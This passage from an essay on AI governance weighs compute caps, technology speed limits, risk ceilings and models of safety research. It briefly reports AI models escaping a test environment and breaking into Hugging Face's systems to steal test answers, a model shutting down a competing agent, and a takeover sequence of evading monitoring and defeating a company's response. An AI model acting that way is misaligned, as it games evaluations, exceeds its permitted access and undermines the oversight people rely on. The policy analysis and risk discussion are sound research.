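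Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap a thousand times higher. The 2025 version of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would limit all the compute that goes into a model's output to $10^{27}$ FLOP, more than anyone had used for a single system at the time. Aguirre wants the cap to stop only a runaway to superintelligence, and would control less extreme systems through strict liability and licensing. He adds a rate limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second on running a model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has no such limit, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well.

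Many legal thresholds only trigger duties. Aguirre would require developers to report any model above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, had a similar but looser rule. California's SB 53 applies from $10^{26}$ FLOP and requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has, since June 2026, recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP for such rules. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of $10^{26}$ could miss capable models.

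The same uncertainty about danger can justify a much lower compute threshold for reporting and testing requirements than for a ban. If the threshold is too low, the requirements make developers of harmless models fill in forms and run some tests, whereas a ban deprives everyone of a useful model.

### Algorithmic progress

A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. If developers need $k$ times less compute each year to reach the same capability, a run at the cap $C$ can do as much after $t$ years as a run of

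$$C\,k^t$$

could do at the start. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year for language models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, they fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as a model's capability increases relative to a benchmark's difficulty. One number cannot capture everything a model does, and the fit is poor on some benchmarks, but the scale can be used to estimate how much compute a given capability required at different dates.

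Applied to the invented bell curve, these rates have a large effect on the risk under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP:

| Years after the cap starts | Equivalent compute at 3× a year | Chance it allows superintelligence | Equivalent compute at 6× a year | Chance it allows superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{24}$ | 2.3% | $10^{24}$ | 2.3% |
| 1 | $3\times10^{24}$ | 4.6% | $6\times10^{24}$ | 6.9% |
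| 2 | $9\times10^{24}$ | 8.6% | $3.6\times10^{25}$ | 17% |
| 3 | $2.7\times10^{25}$ | 15% | $2.2\times10^{26}$ | 33% |

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the same compute does 216 times as much after three years. In less than four years, the strict cap would allow as much as Aguirre's cap allowed at the start.

The regulator could lower the cap every year to compensate, but would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. With sixfold algorithmic gains a year, a cap of $10^{24}$ would have to fall to about $4.6\times10^{21}$ after three years, and 16 unmonitored chips can do that much computation in three and a half days. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the algorithmic gains, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability almost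 eightfold a year.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, as well as large training runs. They note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute by itself as two years of ordinary progress. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the plan, because research ideas are much easier to hide than chips and AI now does part of the research itself. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. If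 algorithmic efficiency also advanced twice as fast, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and a fixed compute cap would weaken as much in 18 months as it otherwise would in three years.

A cap might also slow this progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In one made-up example, a technique saves 10 percent at $10^{20}$ FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, developers would get less from such techniques and might never discover some of them. Growth rates from an uncapped industry may therefore overstate how fast a strict cap would weaken.

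Recent models confirm that compute is a poor guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than to pre-train its predecessor. (Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. A ban at $10^{26}$ FLOP would have allowed these models. Anthropic gave no exact figures, so a ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP might still have stopped them.

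### A speed limit for technology

Aguirre and the treaty drafters start from a disaster they want to prevent. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who counts benefits as well as harms, and they still arrive at a hard limit, though one that can rise as people learn more about the technology.

In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. In each period $t$, a firm chooses the technology's scale $\ell_t$, which can never fall because nobody can undo the spread of a technology. Society's payoff in each period is $v(\theta,\ell)$, where $\theta$ is 1 if the technology is good and 0 if it is bad. The payoff rises with scale if the technology is good and falls with scale if it is bad.

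Running the technology at a larger scale produces evidence about it but risks spreading something harmful. Waiting may also produce evidence, for instance when a side effect takes years to appear, but it delays the benefits. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator.

The firm's payoff is $g(v)$, where $g$ is an increasing convex function with $g(0)=0$. Convexity means that the firm gains disproportionately from success or suffers less from failure than society does. The regulator may use taxes, subsidies or bans, and these may depend on the scale, the date and the firm's past choices. It looks for the policy $\phi$ that solves

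$$\max_\phi\;\min_{\mathcal F,\,g}\;\mathrm{E}\left[\sum_t\beta^{t-1}v(\theta,\ell_t^*)\right],$$

where $\ell_t^*$ is the scale the firm chooses under the policy, $\mathcal F$ is what the firm learns, and $\beta$ discounts the future. So the regulator ranks outcomes by their expected value but guards against the worst case for the two things it can't see, the firm's private information and its preferences.

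The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then forbids the firm to go any faster. Below that limit, the firm pays no tax and receives no subsidy.

In an invented example, a technology runs for two years at a scale of 0, 1 or 10, and its scale cannot be reduced. It has a 60 percent chance of being good. Each unit of scale benefits society by 1 a year if the technology is good and harms it by 2 a year if it is bad. A year at any scale above 0 reveals which it is. Ignoring discounting, society loses 4 on average if the technology starts at 10, but gains 5 if it starts at 1 and expands only if it proves good. A firm that gets all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm expects to gain 10.4 from starting at 10 and 6.4 from starting at 1, so without a limit it starts at 10. The speed limit is therefore 1 in the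 first year, and rises to 10 in the second only if the technology proves good. If a year of waiting would reveal as much, the first-year limit would be 0 and society would gain 6 on average.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1 shows that this kind of limit gives the best worst-case guarantee of any policy they consider. If the firm knows nothing beyond what the regulator knows, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan, so none can guarantee more. If the firm knows more, society never does worse under the limit, because the firm is more eager to expand than society is. Any reason that persuades the firm to stay below the limit must therefore be good enough for society too. In the example, if a private test reveals to the firm at the start whether the technology is bad, the firm stays at 0 when it is, and society's average gain rises from 5 to 6.6. A rule that forced the firm to run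 at exactly 1 would lose this benefit.

Theorem 2 shows that, if there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to abandon it. Whatever has happened so far, no other policy from then on would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Other policies can have an equally good guarantee at the outset. For example, a regulator might pay firms for expanding all the way to the limit, but it would later want to stop because the payment discourages a firm with private bad news from holding back.

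The results depend on several assumptions. The regulator must be able to observe the scale and enforce the limit, and it must have a sound estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad and how much harm it would do. The worst case covers the firm's knowledge and preferences but not errors in that estimate. The results also assume a single firm with no rivals racing it. If the firm were less eager than society to expand, perhaps because customers captured most of the benefit, it might expand too slowly, and a limit would not help.

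### What a speed limit should measure

The limit in this model never falls, so it is a poor fit for FLOP. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a compute limit would have to fall sixfold a year to keep capability constant. The limit should apply to something people can't reverse, such as how capable the available AI systems are or how widely they are used.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an industry speed limit based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to prevent unmonitored self-improvement by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, 2026, that reinforcement learning after pre-training can greatly raise a model's abilities without changing this loss. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876,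 but scored 137. A rule forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors. But a test after training can't prevent the training, which is why Scher and colleagues settled for limits on compute. Training models in small steps would ease this problem, because each model would be only slightly more capable than one already tested. A regulator could use a compute limit to keep each step small, and let a developer train the next model only after the last one had passed its tests.

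Anthropic has adopted a simpler speed limit. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that the company now prepares for six extra weeks before starting large-scale training of each new model. The delay applies until January, when Anthropic will review it and may extend it. Until then, its length doesn't depend on what the company learns, and no competitor has to match it.

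### When a limit is better than a tax

Economists often prefer taxes to limits because a tax lets the firms with the most valuable uses carry on. Weitzman worked out when this is right in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose the value of an additional unit of compute falls by $b$ for each unit already in use, and the harm from an additional unit rises by $d$. The regulator has to choose a tax or a limit before it knows how valuable compute will turn out to be, and its error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Under a limit that binds, developers use the same amount whatever the true value. Under a tax, they use more when compute is more valuable. The average advantage of the tax is

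$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(b-d)}{2b^2}.$$

With $\sigma=2$ and $b=1$, the tax is better than the limit by 1 if $d$ is 0.5 and worse by 6 if $d$ is 4. A limit is better when harm rises steeply, because a small excess then does great damage. The case for a limit is also stronger if the same surprise makes compute both more valuable and more dangerous. A better algorithm can do that, and under a fixed tax developers would respond by using more compute.

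The case for a limit would be strong if the danger line were known, because harm would rise very steeply there. Nobody knows where the line is, so expected harm rises more gradually. In the bell-curve example, the first $10^{24}$ FLOP in a training run bring a 2.3 percent risk of superintelligence, the next $10^{24}$ add 1.3 percentage points, and the next add 1.0. Each additional unit adds less expected harm than the one before, so a tax is better than a limit under Weitzman's formula.

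No developer could pay such a tax, so it would work as a ban. If superintelligence meant extinction, and each of 8 billion lives were worth 10 million dollars, the right charge for the second $10^{24}$ FLOP would be about a quadrillion dollars. A smaller tax, or a fine after the harm was done, would give the developer a reason to gamble, because its liability would be limited.

Uncertainty about how much the firm stands to gain is another reason for a speed limit, which works whatever the amount. In the two-year example, a regulator could instead tax the firm for the nine tenths of expected harm that it doesn't bear, and update the tax as news arrived. The firm would then start at 1, as society wants, unless success were worth more than about 2.7 times as much to the firm as to society. In that case it would pay the tax and start at 10. This argument is based on the worst case, and a regulator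 who was fairly sure of the firm's preferences and maximised a plain average might do better with a tax.

### Whether safeguards only postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safeguards can make AI more dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue similarly that a serious AI failure, defined as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen eventually. The more powerful AI is at the first such failure, the worse we should expect things to be, and safeguards delay that failure until AI is more powerful. So if we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, we shouldn't add safeguards.

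The arithmetic can work this way. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, that the damage grows by a factor $r$ each year, and that each year brings a failure with probability $p$ if none has happened yet. The expected damage from the first failure is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}p\,(1-p)^t\,r^t=\frac{p}{1-r(1-p)},$$

as long as $r(1-p)$ is below 1. With damage growing by half each year, a safeguard that lowers the yearly risk from 50 to 40 percent doubles the expected damage, from 2 to 4.

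One reply is that failure isn't certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are reasons to doubt that the risk will fall quickly, but they don't make failure certain, because failure may never happen if the risk falls fast enough.

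Others reply that the total harm matters more than the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though this makes the first successful attack larger. Cappelen and colleagues respond that, with AI, we can't be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that an early, smaller failure might lead people to prevent them. This is possible, but relying on it means accepting thousands of deaths for a lesson people might not learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model suggests that it is better to hold the scale down and learn from tests and from waiting.

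A third group would reduce the damage from a failure instead of trying to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues think this is useful for ordinary accidents. But they argue that some harm, such as deaths, can't be undone, and that limiting damage may delay failures until AI is more powerful.

A cap can break the argument at its second step. If it stops AI from becoming more powerful, $r$ is 1 and the expected damage is 1 for any $p$. A safeguard then delays the failure without making it worse, and the delay gives people more time to fix the cause. Cappelen and colleagues mention hardware restrictions and a ban on some AI research as policies that might follow from their argument.

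The argument does apply to a cap that weakens or ends suddenly. Suppose a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP holds for three years while algorithms improve sixfold a year, and then the treaty collapses. A developer with enough chips for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP could immediately train a system that would have taken $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP with the algorithms available at the start of the treaty, with no experience of the systems in between. This is one way delay can add risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips shortens the time other countries would have to respond to such an attempt, but they accept this so that people can go on using today's models. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

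## A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe

A government could set a ceiling on each company's monthly chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of limiting compute, which is only a stand-in for danger.

Interest in such limits grew after July 28, 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, because AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a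 test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signers turned to the government because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

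A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American regulators:

1. A temporary pause. Companies stop improving their models and use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Compute floors. Companies must use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, for example.
3. A lag. For AI research, companies may use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
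4. A risk ceiling. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government requires it to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. Existential risk here means AI permanently taking control from humanity, and possibly causing extinction.

Under the second option, companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from their safety compute. An auditor then wouldn't have to decide whether a project is really about safety. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

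The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest options and considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if regulators can implement it well. A ceiling rewards anything that lowers risk. A company could comply by slowing down, withdrawing a model that has misbehaved, or choosing a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient.

### The 1 percent limit as a safety-first rule

The ceiling has the form of Telser's rule. If $X_t$ is a company's gain in month $t$, a profit-seeking company would

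$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{E}(X_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{catastrophe in month } t \mid \text{none before})\le 0.01 .$$

The floor is continued human control over AI. The rule limits the hazard, and it applies afresh every month.

The 1 percent figure comes from an example in which the AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work. It puts the chance of an AI takeover in that period at 75 percent. It also supposes that with a risk ceiling, the United States could lower this to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. A 40 percent chance is a total hazard of 0.51, and dividing that among three companies and 18 months gives 0.95 percent per company per month. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would give only 0.57 percent.

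So 1 percent is roughly the lowest risk the project thinks one country could achieve alone, and nobody has argued that it is acceptable. The regulator acts much like an investor following Roy's rule, making the risk as small as it can without losing the lead. The companies then face Telser's rule, which gives them no reason to reduce their risk below the limit.

### Risk limits in other industries

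The limit is extremely loose by the standards of other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. A risk of 1 percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times as high. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Three AI companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If that catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of death that year would be about 3,000 times the nuclear limit.

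The nuclear rules also have a lower threshold, at one in a million, below which a risk is broadly acceptable. Between the two thresholds, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, which would give a company whose risk is 0.9 percent a reason to keep lowering it.

The total permitted risk also depends on the number of AI companies, because the 1 percent limit applies to each company separately and there is no limit on the total. If a fourth company reached the frontier, the permitted risk would rise from about 3 to 4 percent a month. By contrast, the regulator of American rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

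Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a decision on a risk limit alone, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They would use the limit mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safety measures. Exceeding the limit could also require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. They would give risk limits a more direct role if the estimates improved.

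### How much safety research a ceiling requires

A ceiling may also be impossible to keep. The economist Li Gan works out when this happens in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a model of a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, $F$, runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, $S$. The hazard per month is

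$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

As in the earlier example of developers climbing ten steps, using AI carries a hazard per month, $h(F)$, and advancing it carries a hazard per unit of capability gained, $k(F)$. Multiplying $k(F)$ by the speed of progress, $\dot F$, gives a monthly hazard. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in $S$ (the natural logarithm of 2) halves them.

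Gan adds a deadline for each level of capability, which may arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the laboratory has at most 30. The ceiling on the risk of catastrophe is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

The most capable model would have a hazard of $h(1)=2.82$ a month if nobody had done any safety research. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a month is 94 percent.) This is about 57 times the ceiling. Four steps show what that implies:

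1. The final model must comply. Its hazard is at least $h(1)e^{-S}$, so the laboratory needs $S\ge\ln 57$, or about 4.05, by the end.
2. Learning has a maximum speed. At the laboratory's usual safety share, 5 percent of its compute, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using all the compute multiplies the share by 20 but learning by only 2.74, because of diminishing returns. Knowledge then grows by 0.236 a month.
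3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a minimum of 17.2 months.
4. If safety research is only $a$ times as productive as assumed, the minimum becomes $17.2/a$ months. This fits into 30 months only if $a$ is at least 0.57.

The result holds for every possible schedule, because pausing or reordering work can't produce knowledge faster than the maximum rate. A regulator who can't rule out a productivity below 0.57 can't promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The productivity actually needed is higher than 0.57, because that figure assumes the laboratory spends all its compute on safety, in which case it would never develop the final model.

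The knowledge required depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so a much stricter ceiling takes only moderately more research. The AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent per company would raise the minimum from 17.2 to 19.3 months and the necessary productivity to 0.64. Aviation's limit is about 67,000 times stricter than the ceiling in the model, but meeting it would take only 64 months, assuming that a month of research always removes the same percentage of the hazard, however small the hazard already is. Even then, the laboratory would break the aviation limit on the first day, because its first model has a hazard of 0.00235 a month before any safety research, about 3,200 times that limit.

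### Learning first, then developing

To show that a laboratory can keep both promises, Gan constructs a schedule called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then develops them exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

The second phase does little to slow development because the laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year. Capability research that would have taken half the compute a year earlier now takes an eighth, so the other seven eighths can go to safety research while development continues.

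This schedule works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the first year produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the next 18 months produce 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The schedule needs more than the 4.05 units in the proof because the proof counted only the hazard of using the final model. Developing the model at full speed doubles the hazard, and offsetting that takes another 0.69 units. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, nobody knows whether any schedule would work.

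With safety research at a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This understates the benefit because the 75 percent figure is based on fully productive safety research. If research were half as productive, the risk at full speed would be 94 percent.

Customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The percentage is small only because growing compute makes the later years so valuable. The first five years are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two, so customers lose almost twice the value of the first two years.

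Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss of value. A regulator who could rule out a research productivity below 1 could let the laboratory learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers during development. This schedule would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, with an 8 percent risk if the productivity were exactly 1. The original schedule would carry a risk of only 2 percent at that productivity, so part of the reduction in lost value comes from accepting more risk.

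The schedule works best if safety methods developed on early models also protect much stronger ones. If half the knowledge becomes useless by the end, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07. Researchers who study today's models can't yet know how much of what they learn will carry over.

### The judgments behind the numbers

The proof doesn't depend on the numbers, most of which are guesses. The 75 and 40 percent risks, the 18 months, the 12-month deadline and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's example. For illustration, Gan chose the division of compute, the diminishing returns to research and the even split between the two kinds of hazard. The six-month doubling of compute has the best support, because training compute has grown at about that rate since the early 2010s.

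Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research, 8.3 percent a month, isn't measured either. It is derived by assuming that the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent is what a 12-month pause would achieve if the laboratory's compute stood still. If the risk fell only to 60 percent, the same method would give about 3.6 percent a month. With the ceiling unchanged, the minimum learning time would then be about 31.5 months, which is past the deadline.

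The starting risk matters just as much. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for this kind of outcome. If the starting risk is 10 percent instead of 75 and the ceiling stays the same, the minimum falls to about 6 months and the necessary productivity to 0.21. Someone who accepts the lower estimate may reasonably think the ceiling is easy to stay under, but they would probably also want a stricter one.

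A slower takeoff changes the results less. If development took 36 months at full speed, one productivity level would fall from 0.57 to 0.50 and the other from 0.69 to 0.59. But customers would lose 43 percent of the five-year value instead of 13 percent, because they would have to wait until month 48.

### Fixed shares of compute or a fixed ceiling

Under compute floors, once the regulator has fixed the shares, the speed of development depends only on how much compute goes into capability research. The dates therefore stay the same whether safety research succeeds or fails, but the risk changes. A ceiling instead keeps the monthly risk within its limit by letting the dates change. Weitzman's comparison of taxes and limits has the same structure.

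Gan compares the two, with both set to cause a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. The floors leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and reserve 25 percent for safety. Under the ceiling, the laboratory runs at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the spare research compute to safety. The hazards are rescaled so that the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row:

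| Productivity of safety research | Delay with floors | Total risk with floors | Delay with ceiling | Total risk with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 64.5% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |
| None | 12 months | 80% | never finishes | – |

With the floors, the laboratory always meets the deadline, but the outcome is slightly worse than at full speed if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory then spends longer with dangerous models. With the ceiling, it misses the deadline whenever research is less productive than assumed. At half or a quarter of the assumed productivity, the ceiling also leads to a higher total risk than full speed, because the laboratory spends years just below the limit.

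This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which prefers the ceiling. The project argues that fixed shares slow development mostly in the early stages, when extra time is worth least, because the danger is greater later and more capable AI can then help with the safety research. In the basic version of the model, however, a month of research is equally productive at any stage, and early research is more valuable because it protects everything that follows.

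The disagreement therefore depends on whether better AI makes safety research more productive. If productivity triples as capability rises, the ceiling lowers the risk by 65 percentage points and the floors by 63. If safety research benefits from growing compute, the figures are 74 and 71. The ceiling is slightly more effective in both cases, but in the basic version the floors lower the risk by 48 points more than the ceiling does. Across ten versions of the model, the floors lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, while the ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. A regulator who doesn't know which version is right has good reason to prefer the floors to a ceiling that companies meet only at the last moment.

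The lag looks weaker because it slows research most just after capability has risen fastest, which is near the end, when every extra month is dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, a lag that delayed development by 12 months would raise the risk by 17 points.

The effect of a pause depends on its timing. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything, because compute keeps growing in the meantime and the laboratory later passes through the dangerous levels faster. The same pause in month 15 raises the risk by 8 points. The early pause could also raise the risk if faster steps are more dangerous, but this version of the model assumes they are not.

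### Why a monthly ceiling doesn't limit the total

A laboratory that spent all 30 months exactly at the ceiling would have a total hazard of

$$30\times0.0492=1.476,\qquad 1-e^{-1.476}\approx 77\%.$$

That is slightly more than the 75 percent risk at full speed. The AI Futures Project's limit of 1 percent a month for each of three companies would allow a total risk of about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30 months.

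Actual schedules stay below the ceiling for part of the time, but how far below depends on the laboratory. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a laboratory that slows only when it reaches the ceiling finishes 12 months late and has a 64.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the same ceiling, a laboratory that follows learn-then-replay also finishes 12 months late but has a 2 percent chance of causing one.

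A company that looks far enough ahead may start safety research early so that the ceiling doesn't delay it later. But a company that considers only the current month, as the monthly form of Telser's rule allows, has no reason to start early while its risk is below the limit.

The ceiling can rule out the safer of two plans. Suppose that as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive, but half of what researchers learn early is useless by the end. The best time for a 12-month pause is then month 9, which lowers the total risk by 47.9 points. A ceiling of 0.15 a month forbids that pause because it leaves the final models slightly too dangerous. The laboratory has to wait until month 13.5 to pause, when research is more productive, and the total risk falls by only 43.2 points.

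A limit on the total risk would avoid these problems, much as a cap on a whole batch of jobs protected the operator better than a cap on each job. If the regulator allowed a total risk of 8 percent, the monthly hazards could add up to at most 0.083. A laboratory at the monthly ceiling would use that up in less than two months. A total limit would still require the same safety knowledge and the same time to acquire it, and the regulator would have to keep track of the risk companies had already taken.

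### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Both kinds of limit require someone to estimate the hazard of an unprecedented event. Even if the hazard never changed, a regulator would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the hazard was below 1 percent a month. Three companies would take more than eight years to accumulate that record, but the dangerous period in the example lasts 18 months. Regulators also couldn't learn from an AI takeover as airline regulators learn from accidents, because they would have no later chance to apply the lessons.

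Assessors therefore have to build the estimate from smaller parts. Suppose a takeover requires a model to attempt one, evade monitoring and defeat the company's response. If an assessor gives each step a 20 percent chance in a given month, assuming the earlier steps succeed, the risk is 0.8 percent and the company complies. At 25 percent, the risk is 1.6 percent and the company has to slow down. Few people could justify choosing 20 percent over 25 for events that have never happened.

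Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, and asking different assessors to estimate each step so that none of them can steer the result. They also warn that if the baseline lets a company subtract the risk its competitors would create anyway, each company can excuse its recklessness by pointing to the others.

So far, the companies' own assessments use words instead of numbers, so a regulator can't tell from them whether the risk is above or below 1 percent a month. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's misaligned models was "very low, but not fully negligible". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In one controlled experiment, its model Claude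 Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent.

Outside reviewers have found the reasoning behind these ratings weak. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the risks of automated AI research. In October, METR reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed with the conclusion. METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

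That doubt is a serious problem for a ceiling. Models' limited capability is a good reason to think the risk is low today, but that reason disappears as models improve. By the time the ceiling started to matter, assessors would have to rely on methods that METR doesn't trust.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty because outsiders can't fully check an assessment that relies on unpublished evidence and have to trust the assessor. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to thezvi, the public version of METR's November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research also omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

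The AI Futures Project shares many of these doubts. It expects companies to press assessors for lower estimates, and worries that a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked without anyone being able to prove bias. Fixed shares of compute are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company. The project also fears that a ceiling would reward companies for keeping next month's risk low rather than for doing research whose benefits come years later.

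Even the catastrophe is hard to define. An early sign of takeover, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, is somewhat vague, and people may disagree about whether it counts. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, may come long after governments have lost the power to respond.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that outside assessment is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which examined the danger from AI agents inside the companies. But a ceiling would require a numerical estimate of risk, and the AI Futures Project notes that METR's assessment doesn't give one.

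Until assessors can give risk estimates that others trust, a regulator would do better to enforce rules on things that auditors can count, such as shares of compute, and to use the estimates to decide how strict those rules should be. Better measurements of safety research would help with both. Assessors could start by checking how many safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

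## How much to spend on lowering the risk

Safety research uses money and compute that could go to other work, so a planner has to decide how much to spend on it. An expected-utility maximiser assigns a dollar value to survival and spends until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. A safety-first planner can instead set a budget in advance and spend all of it on making a catastrophe as unlikely as possible.

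### Pricing a life

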